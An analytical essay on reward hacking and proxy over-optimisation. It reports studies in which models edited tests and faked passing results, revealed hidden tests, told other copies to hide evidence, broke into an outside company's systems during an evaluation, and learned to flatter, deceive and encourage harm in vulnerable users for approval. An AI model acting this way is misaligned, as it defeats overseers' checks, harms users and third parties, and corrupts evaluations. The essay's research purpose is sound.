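The total in this example cannot fall below 10, because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns losses without such a limit. They show that optimisation eventually pushes the total below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typically the case when each attribute has diminishing returns or rising costs. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able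 to fall far enough.

The model fits liberty quite well, because people who are free to refuse the drug will hold the average score down. It may also fit lucidity, since a clear-headed person can notice what is wrong with her life. It fits health less well. In the model, an omitted attribute never helps the score, but sick people tend to rate their lives lower, so keeping people well can raise it.

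In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that employees with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their framework to AI and concludes that reward hacking is a "structural inevitability" whenever the true objective has more dimensions than the evaluation. I think it's plausible that some distortion is inevitable, but it need not be disastrous. A teacher who teaches to the test neglects other things, but the pupils still learn something.

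### Can a proxy be impossible to hack?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a designer could be sure that a higher score would never mean a worse outcome. They call a score and a true reward *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

They prove that, when a system may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the score or the true reward gives every policy the same value. A survey that everyone always answered with a seven would be unhackable but useless. Summaries often mention only the constant case, as does the paper's abstract, so readers may think that even a perfect score could be hacked.

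A coin toss shows why even a slight disagreement between the score and the true reward can make the pair hackable. Suppose that the best policy gets 1 from both, the worst gets 0 from both, and a third gets 0.6 from the score but 0.4 from the true reward. A system could also toss a fair coin and follow either the best policy or the worst, for an expected 0.5 on both. The third policy beats the coin toss on the score and loses to it on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. However small the disagreement about the third policy, some weighted coin has an expected value between the policy's two values, and the same argument applies. The argument assumes that the system sticks to the result of one toss, but Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem to systems that choose afresh at every step. The result also holds if the designers consider only policies that come close to the maximum score.

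The result changes if the system chooses from a finite list of policies. As long as the policies differ in what they do, some unhackable score always exists that is neither constant nor a perfect copy of the true ranking, though it need not be a simpler version of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms, which the owner would prefer.

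Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a score as hackable if it ranks *any* two policies in the opposite order to the true goal, including policies that no system would ever find. By this definition, a dishwashing robot's score is hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of safety without showing that anything will go wrong.

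Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a narrower definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The score must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, so that it looks like a sensible target. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The search example meets this definition if the reference is to pick policies at random, because the score correlates well with benefit, and always choosing the drug gives a benefit of −10, while random picking averages about zero.

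### Measuring over-optimisation

Whether optimisation goes wrong in this way in trained systems is an empirical question, and answering it requires a measure of how far optimisation has changed a system. Most researchers use *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If a system used to produce an output x with probability Q(x) and now produces it with probability P(x), the KL divergence of P from Q is the sum, over all outputs, of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)). This is the average, over the system's present outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. If a planner used to pick policies at random, and so drugged people one time in 10,000, but now always drugs them, the KL divergence is log 10,000, or about 9.2.

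A simple way to optimise is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a system produces n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its KL divergence from the original system is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.2 for n = 10,000. The square roots are 1.9 and 2.9. In the first version of the search example, before the drug was added, the expected benefits for the same values of n were 1.8 and 2.7, so benefit grew almost in proportion to the square root of KL divergence.

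Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect of harder optimisation in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose with the proxy score at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

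With d for the square root of KL divergence, they fitted two curves to the gold score R:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, and the gains are gone at 25. The second curve bends more gently, and reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence both to improve the model and to make it worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

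"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets its two constants, α and β, using Goodhart's law. Ordinary regressional error reduces α, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy. With normally distributed noise alone, however, the true reward would never start to fall. The paper attributes most of the fall, and hence β, to extremal effects, which occur as the language model starts to produce answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. The drug in the search example corresponds to these unfamiliar answers.

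Proxies with more parameters gave a smaller β, and more training data also helped. But a language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. This counts against the idea that a more capable system over-optimises sooner, though Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, so the fitted constants can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The gold model, unlike a person, could not be flattered or drugged, and the experiments did not cover errors in people's own judgement, which matter when the score is someone's approval. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to actively manipulate the proxy, and they warned that the curves might fail for models that could.

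### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also describes methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the truth, and the curve fitted with half the error of a quadratic one.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In its theory, the gain in true reward is limited to roughly a constant times √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designers allow. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation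 is wasted unless the designers also collect more data. Data is a very slow remedy if the rule is taken literally, because to double the attainable gain, the designers would have to raise the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion.

The experiments clearly show slow growth of this kind, but they give weaker evidence for the exact formula. With the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gains and log M explained 99.0 per cent. The square root's advantage was clearer with the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues used a model in place of people, and they approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing answers. Their theory also excludes anything like the drug, because it assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, so a system that has run out of information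 can do no worse, on average, than pick an answer at random.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, start from the opposite assumption, that the present world is far better than nearly anything else a powerful system could turn it into. They argue that catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence. A robot with random control settings falls over and lies there harmlessly, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly generated goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, probably with terrible results for people.

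Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a capable enough system will cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that judges only outcomes, as a happiness score does. To prevent this, the designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The paper also shows that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, much as a search of 200 policies did best in the example above. The main point to dispute is whether the present world is as exceptional as the paper assumes, since the conclusion is much weaker if many other reachable outcomes are tolerable.

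In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) finds a different kind of limit, which applies even to an AI that is trying to cooperate. A perfectly rational person and a perfectly rational machine exchange messages until they probably agree, to within a small margin, about how good the outcome of a task is. In Nayebi's protocol, the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of states the task can be in. A task with 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion states. Nayebi also proves that this kind of burden is unavoidable in general when there are exponentially many tasks or agents.

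In a later version of the paper, Nayebi argues that some reward hacking is inevitable when the space of tasks is large, because overseers who check a finite sample will miss rare states with large losses. The search example shows how this could happen. An auditor who checked 1,000 policies at random would miss the drug nine times out of ten, and she would need about 30,000 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. She could instead wait until the planner had chosen a policy and inspect that one before anyone carried it out. A single check would then be enough, if she could recognise that the policy involved drugging people. Nayebi's result implies that perfect coverage is unrealistic, but not that every failure will be serious or go unnoticed.

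### When a proxy is safe to optimise

None of these results shows that optimising a proxy is generally harmful. If the proxy's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the benefit, searching harder always increases the benefit, though by less than it increases the score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimisation improved the true reward for some time before reducing it, so stopping early would have kept the gain.

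A proxy is also safe if the system can't change anything the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the omitted attributes stay fixed and the score values the others correctly, every gain in the score is a real gain. Limiting the system to a short list of options, like the earlier planner's parks, clinics and wage subsidies, may also make a proxy safe if people have looked at each option and would accept any of them. Even the worst error would then lead to a tolerable result.

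## Would a system capable of this not know that it was unwanted?

To drug a whole population, a machine would have to predict how the drug would change people's survey answers and expect doctors and officials to try to stop it. A machine that understood people this well would almost certainly know that nobody wanted the drug. Critics of the example think this makes the story incoherent, while its defenders think the machine could know this and drug people anyway. For years they could argue only about imaginary machines, but researchers can now look for cases where trained ones do things they know people don't want.

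### Loosemore's objection

Loosemore treats the dopamine drip, Muehlhauser's jars and Yudkowsky's smiley-faces as versions of one mistake. Each story describes a machine that is too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet believes that benevolence might mean doing something to people violently against their will. If a person proposed bottling everyone to make them happy, he writes, most of us would question that person's sanity. He finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it makes the same proposal.

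A defender could answer that machines need not think like people, so Loosemore rests his case on logical consistency. Any advanced machine would know that it makes mistakes. Some of its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and new information can overturn what it believes. It also has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where it stopped. In the scenario, the machine goes ahead with the drip even when its engineers tell it that the plan conflicts with what they intended and must come from a design error. Loosemore calls the assumption behind this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility." Under this doctrine, once the system has reached a conclusion, no protest can lead it to suspect its own reasoning. He argues that a machine that knew it was fallible and still followed the doctrine would contradict itself, and that no superintelligence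 could tolerate the contradiction.

He also discusses a remedy, "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they meant. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and thought it a very good idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore replies that a machine which must check before it acts would also have to check before rewiring anyone. This is a fair point against Yudkowsky's example, because "get approval first" and "maximise approval" are different rules. The first rule blocks the rewiring as long as the machine counts it as needing approval.

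### Knowing and caring

The usual reply has become a slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care". On this view, the machine understands that people object and can use that fact to predict who will resist, but the objection has no effect on how it ranks its plans.

The figures from the earlier illustration show why this involves no contradiction. The drug would raise average reported happiness to 9.5, and the best public services would raise it to 7.4. Suppose the engineers' protest leads the machine to conclude that the drug has a one in ten chance of failing and leaving the average at 5. The drug's expected score falls to 9.05, which is still well above 7.4. To change the machine's choice, the engineers would have to convince it that the drug was almost as likely to fail as to work. Telling it that the plan is wrong, or that they never meant this, doesn't change the expected happiness score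 of either option. The machine can therefore accept that any of its beliefs may be wrong and still choose the drug.

Loosemore could answer that the machine should doubt its goal as well as its predictions. But to find a goal mistaken, it needs some other standard to judge the goal by. If its deeper aim were to do what its designers meant, it could discover that the survey score was a poor version of that aim. A machine with no aim beyond the score could still recognize that its designers had made an error, but this would give it no reason to stop pursuing the score.

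Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes a comparison from a 2017 research agenda by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because sex leads to reproduction, but people who learn this do not start to find contraceptives abhorrent. They understand the process that shaped their desires without caring about its "purpose".

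The comparison shows that a system can understand its purpose without being motivated to pursue it, but not that this will usually happen. Nobody tried to make people care about the purpose of natural selection, whereas engineers can try to make a machine care about theirs. A designer might, for instance, tell the machine to adopt people's real values as soon as it is clever enough to work them out. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, objected that designers have to put this instruction into the machine as code or training before it is clever, so the instruction depends on their own imperfect grasp of what they want. If they describe "real values" badly, the machine will still follow the bad description once it is clever.

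### Different machines

The two sides disagree partly because they picture different designs. The defenders picture a machine with an explicit objective and a separate process that searches for whatever scores best on it. The machine uses its knowledge in the search, and the objective stays as the designers wrote it. Loosemore calls this kind of machine a "Canonical Logical AI" and points out that nobody has built one with general intelligence.

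He prefers what he calls "swarm relaxation", in which huge numbers of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single statement of the goal controls everything, and context shapes the system's motives just as it shapes its thinking. "Make people happy" would be tied to consent, honesty, the avoidance of harm and thousands of other considerations, so a plan to drug people would conflict with most of them. He cites the roughly seven billion human beings as working examples. He also predicts that a badly designed logical machine would detect its own contradiction and rebuild itself along these lines.

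That last prediction depends on the alleged contradiction, and a machine that merely has an unfortunate goal has no reason to rebuild itself. The preference for swarm relaxation is more plausible, because a system with many competing considerations is less likely to sacrifice everything to one of them. Human beings are mixed evidence for the safety of such a system, however, because a mind can take everything into account and still give other people's wishes too little weight. An embezzler, for example, knows that his employer objects to embezzlement and may even feel bad about it.

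Another defence of the objection is that developers would train such a machine on thousands of ordinary jobs before anyone trusted it with a nation's happiness. A system that knitted a doll-sized jumper because nobody had mentioned a size would never get past the early stages. A machine that became powerful would therefore have a long record of doing what people meant. But pleasing people is also the best way for a weak machine to raise a badly chosen score, as in Bostrom's story of the project sponsor. Developers may still manage to train a habit of asking first that the machine keeps when it becomes powerful. Argument alone cannot settle whether training produces such a habit or only an imitation that lasts as long as it helps the machine raise its score.

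### The argument from language models

Barnett updated the objection after OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that followed most instructions sensibly. He argues that an assistant can fail to do what someone intends either because the instructions don't capture the intention or because the assistant doesn't want to follow them. In his reading, MIRI's researchers expected both problems to be hard, and GPT-4 is evidence that the first is easier than they thought.

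Barnett's examples of the old expectation resemble the drugging case. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Barnett does not expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron.

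Many readers thought he was claiming that MIRI had expected machines not to understand human values, but he denies making that claim. His claim is about *value identification*, or specification, which means obtaining an explicit function that rates how good or bad any outcome is. A machine might understand human values and still be no use for this, because it could lie or say nothing. GPT-4 answers moral questions openly and about as reasonably as an ordinary person. Engineers could therefore ask a later model to judge proposed outcomes and use its answers as a "human value function". He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value, or that such a function would make a system care.

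In the drugging example, a planner would propose policies and a language model would assess whether people would want each one. Almost any current model would reject secretly drugging the water supply, even if the designers had never thought of drugs. The weakness of the fixed penalty in the original argument was that the designers had to think of drugs in advance.

A year later, Barnett thought he had written the first version carelessly, so he restated its main point. Around 2015, he says, many people on the forum LessWrong expected general AI to pursue an assigned goal to its logical extreme. Language models usually act on what the user means instead, so he considers the old worry misguided about current models. One reviewer agreed that opinion had shifted, saying that people in 2007 believed only a superintelligence could extract human values, and that by then it would be too late. By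 2023, according to the reviewer, a language model could extract an approximate version without killing anyone.

MIRI's side answers that the hard part was always making a system care about human values, and that a good description of those values is of little use if the system has other motives. Barnett partly rebuts this by citing statements from before 2018 that present specification as a serious difficulty in its own right. His evidence supports him on the history. But the drugging example depends more on whether a good judge stays good when a powerful planner searches for plans the judge will approve.

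If the judge is a trained model, its verdict is another proxy, and the results on over-optimisation apply to it. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, which is an excellent record for ordinary requests. A planner that examines 100,000 harmful plans and keeps only those the judge approves would still be left with about ten. Some might involve drugging people, described in reassuring terms. Barnett's point still holds in a weaker form, because ten approved plans are far fewer than 100,000, and a planner that stays within ordinary policies may never come across them.

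### Cheating in full knowledge

Loosemore argued that a capable machine could not knowingly act against its designers' intentions. Barnett made the more modest claim that language models usually do what people mean. Researchers can test both claims by giving models automatically scored tasks and looking for cases where they raise the score without doing the task.

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. The report examined runs by o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, and in about 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, a smaller set of research-engineering tasks. METR suggested that the gap was partly because models could see the scoring code in RE-Bench. Among other methods, o3 replaced the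 function that measured elapsed time, so that its program appeared to run faster than it did. When METR later asked o3 ten times whether its conduct matched what the user had intended, it said no every time.

That answer is direct evidence that o3 knew its behaviour was unwanted and went ahead anyway. But the question hints that something may be wrong, and a model might answer no for that reason alone. The answer also came after the run, so o3 might not have considered whether it was cheating until it was asked.

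A controlled test removes some of this uncertainty. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests that check the code in programming tasks, making them contradict the written instructions. In a "one-off" task, they changed a single expected result, for example from 2 to 3. In a "conflicting" task, they kept the original check and added a second that required a different result for the same input. No solution that followed the instructions could pass, so the pass rate measured cheating directly. For the tasks taken from real software projects, they also confirmed that the known correct solution failed the altered tests.

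The researchers told the models to follow the written instructions over the tests. GPT-5 still passed 76 per cent of the one-off tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting tasks that involved repairing real, multi-file software. It passed 2.9 per cent of the one-off tasks that required only a single short function. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote objects that compared as equal to anything, or functions that counted how often the test had called them and changed their answer based on the count. The last kind of function is useless to anyone who wants working software, and it is hard to see why a model would write one unless it had registered, in some form, that correct code would not pass.

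How often the models cheated depended heavily on what the researchers told them and what else they could do. The table gives the rates for conflicting tasks.

| Situation | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short functions, loose instructions | over 85% | over 85% |
| Short functions, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Multi-file software, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| The same, with an option to stop and ask for a human | 9% | 12% |

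Cheating rates stayed above 85 per cent even when the researchers removed "pass all tests" from the loosest instructions, a phrase that might have excused the model for putting the tests first. The strict instructions told the model to stop if it found a faulty test, explain the fault, and not bend the code to fit. This general instruction about what to do in a conflict prevented cheating without listing the possible tricks. On the harder software tasks, however, the same kind of instruction made much less difference. GPT-5 cheated on 66 per cent of the conflicting tasks with looser instructions and 54 per cent with strict ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 55 and 50 per cent.

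The option to stop resembles Loosemore's checking code on a small scale. A model that found an error in the task could send a fixed phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run. This helped GPT-5 and o3 a great deal, which supports his view that a system should be able to refer a conflict to people, but it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The results also count against his view that checking would follow from intelligence alone, because models able to work out elaborate ways around a test often did not raise the problem until the researchers gave them a way to do so.

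More capable models generally cheated more in this study, although the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Giving models several attempts, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate on conflicting software tasks from 33 to 38 per cent. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero but made models worse at the original, honest tasks.

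Some apparent cheating comes from confusion about what the user wants. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for reward hacking, identified nine problems whose written description did not determine the answer the tests expected. In some of them the expected answer was arbitrary, so a model could hardly pass without copying it from the tests or changing the tests. Models cheated much more on these problems than on clear ones. A model that copies an arbitrary answer may reasonably believe that the tests define the task. A defender of Barnett would offer this innocent explanation first, and it probably explains some of the cheating METR found as well. The explanation fits less well where the instructions told the model to stop.

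### When the score depends on how one counts cheating

A year after its study of o3, METR found that cheating had made one of its main measurements unreliable. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, on software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one case the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

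The estimate changed enormously with the treatment of these runs:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An evaluator who looked only at the automatic score would have credited the model with a horizon about 24 times longer than the standard method gives. A government that looked only at a happiness survey would make the same kind of error about a drugged population. METR considers none of the three estimates robust and thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's approval of the post, but METR reports that it did not change its conclusions in response to the review.

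METR also lists concealing misbehaviour among the model's undesirable tendencies, and the incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence. Concealment is better evidence that the model knew its behaviour was unwanted than an answer to a leading question, since there is little point in hiding something from people who would approve of it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the behaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious faults. But it warned that a future model that showed much less misconduct might have learned to avoid detection.

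In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### From coding tests to people

These cases are strong evidence against the claim that the idea of a capable machine knowingly misbehaving is incoherent. The models are also a problem for Loosemore's choice of designs, because they are large neural networks without a hand-written goal or a separate logic engine, which makes them much closer to his swarm relaxation than to his Canonical Logical AI. They have learned a vast amount of context about what people want, and some still cheated when the instructions told them what to do instead.

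Barnett's claim holds up better because he wrote that models *usually* follow the user's intention. A rate of 0.7 per cent on HCAST is consistent with that, and even GPT-5's worst results came from tasks designed so that models could succeed only by cheating. But usually following the user's intention is not very reassuring where a single failure could affect millions of people.

None of the models tried to drug anyone, and cheating on a coding test is weak evidence that they would. Almost everyone regards poisoning a water supply as monstrous, while a programmer who uses a trick to make a failing test pass breaks a rule that other programmers break too. A model that has learned from human writing and feedback will probably reflect this difference. Developers also reward models for passing tests many thousands of times during training, but don't reward them in a comparable way for medicating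 people without their consent, so it isn't surprising if models come to pursue passing tests for its own sake.

The break-in at Hugging Face is more worrying than an edited test because it affected an outside company. It shows that agents pursuing something connected with a score can cross a boundary unrelated to the assigned task. But their targets were still computer systems, and the exercise was about attacking such systems. Harming people would require a model to overcome much stronger training against doing so, as well as many practical obstacles.

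The remaining risk depends on how much weight a system gives to what it knows people want when going against their wishes would earn a higher score. Training can increase or decrease that weight, and some methods have reduced cheating. The problem is particularly difficult for a model trained to win its users' approval, because the people whose wishes it should respect also supply its score.

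## What happens when the score is someone's stated satisfaction?

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. The clicks are free for the company to collect, and more thumbs-up should mean happier customers. A company that trains its model on those clicks has built a small version of the happiness survey, because it rewards the model for people's stated satisfaction when the intended objective is to help them.

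The mildest way to raise this score without helping anyone is *sycophancy*, unwarranted agreement or praise that pleases the user. Most developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, a model can gain reward by flattering them. A model that does this is reward hacking in the same sense as the boat that circled its targets.

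A model may also learn some sycophancy from the flattery in human writing, before anyone rates its answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that researchers have not settled how much comes from each source. Their experiment avoids much of this difficulty because they started with a model that mostly behaved well and observed how training on approval changed it.

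### Training on thumbs-up

The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already received safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up to especially good conversations and a thumbs-down to especially bad ones. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a training method that can use such labels without comparing pairs of answers, then made the model more likely to produce answers like the approved ones. The updated model went into the next round, and training continued until user satisfaction stopped rising.

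Other language models played the users and wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations across four settings. Williams and colleagues divided these settings into 28 sub-environments, such as theft or substance abuse.

| Setting | Sub-environments | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | A user wants support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
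| Booking | 4 | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | 8 | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers, so that the user tries it |
| Politics | 4 | A user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the model almost never encouraged harm, apart from some cases in the advice setting. Approval could reinforce only answers the model produced, so harmful ones first had to appear by chance. The model still learned to give them within a few rounds, and they grew more extreme. In therapy conversations, it came to encourage violence, theft and drug use, and gave tips on how to do them. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

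In therapy talk and politics, the model mostly told people what they already wanted to hear. The drugging example goes further because it changes people so that they give better answers, and the other two settings contain small versions of this. When the booking tool failed, the model sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, since a user who decided to stay at home would have no failed booking to complain about.

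The advice setting is even closer to drugging people for a higher score. Users who went ahead with the harmful action had a good experience and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model could raise its score by getting them to do it. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and it is, since they guaranteed the good experience themselves. But within that setup, the model did learn to get better ratings by encouraging the harmful action.

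### Two users in a hundred

Most people would not approve of a therapist who encouraged a relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. "Gameable" users, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging their harmful urges. The other users seemed independent and did not reward this behavior.

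Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to pick them out. It encouraged their harmful urges and gave the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. In one demonstration, the same model treated two users differently when only their character traits differed. The result also held when the gameable users were not described as gullible, as long as something else about them gave the model a clue.

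A made-up example shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose ordinary users rate sound advice 0.6 on average and encouragement 0.1, while gameable users rate sound advice 0.2 and encouragement 0.9.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.592 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.116 |
| Sound advice for most, encouragement for gameable users | 0.606 |

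Encouraging everyone would lower the score sharply. Encouraging only the gameable users raises it by just 0.014, but the reward doesn't penalize this. The developers would see a tiny improvement in average satisfaction and no sign of where it came from. A test on 50 randomly chosen users would include no gameable ones 36 per cent of the time.

Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did no better. Many of Williams and colleagues' models scored about the same on them as before training, even when every user had been gameable. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

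Given this result, a system could still drug some people even if most would hate being drugged. Drugging everyone should lower the average score, because most people would answer angrily. But a system that can tell people apart can avoid this penalty by drugging only those who would say they were satisfied.

Williams and colleagues gave a model trained with 10 per cent gameable users a hidden scratchpad to reason in before answering. Unlike o3, which admitted that its cheating was not what the user intended, this model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. It was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit, and it rarely wrote down a plainly harmful motive. A scratchpad may not reflect how a model really reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about motives, but it suggests that an overseer who reads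 such a model's reasoning could find a sincere-looking argument for drugging people.

### Two safeguards that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up 75 per cent of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. But the models scored better on the public benchmarks, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

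They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge that could veto conversations before the chatbot learned from them. They tried a general question about harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. A fourth version trained the chatbot to avoid the vetoed answers instead of discarding them. The veto often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

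The booking setting shows one way the veto went wrong. The judge recognised lies about successful bookings, so instead of learning to lie, the model learned to steer users away from booking, which the judge was more likely to let through. Users would probably have discovered the lie eventually, but they might never have noticed the steering.

In therapy talk and politics, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to give harmful answers from the borderline conversations that remained. A veto like this blocks some answers, but users can still be manipulated, so training favours answers that please them and pass the judge. A happiness-maximising planner forbidden to drug people might similarly persuade them to drug themselves.

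### What simulated users can prove

The experiment is good evidence that if some users reward harmful answers and the model can recognise those users, ordinary optimisation can teach it to find them without anyone intending it to. It is weak evidence of how many such people exist, because Williams and colleagues wrote that tendency into the simulated users. Real people give less clear clues about themselves, and they also change their minds, complain to their friends and stop using a product.

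Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion requires only a small minority of users to give bad feedback, which seems a modest assumption. People like validation, they often rate an answer before its consequences arrive, and they cannot see everything a chatbot does. Repeatedly retraining a model on real users in these situations would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so the researchers cite a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human raters about whether their answers were correct. Paid raters should be harder to exploit individually than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

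Later trials have studied how real people react to sycophancy. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes one in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with socialising in person and were more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that counted return visits would have recorded this result as a success. The trial tested how sycophancy affects people but not how training can produce it, which the simulations studied. Neither covers the whole process from real users' feedback to harm, but a case involving a commercial product came close in 2025.

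### An update that users liked

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives the most detailed explanation.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

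Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal gives a balanced answer 8 points and a flattering answer 5, while users' clicks give them 6 and 8. If the two signals count equally, the balanced answer wins by 7 to 6.5. The flattering answer wins once clicks count for more than 60 per cent of the total. Either of two changes that each added 6 percentage points to the clicks' share would leave the balanced answer ahead, but together they would raise the share from 50 to 62 per cent and reverse the ranking. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real weights.

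OpenAI's tests before the release failed partly because none of the evaluations it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update.

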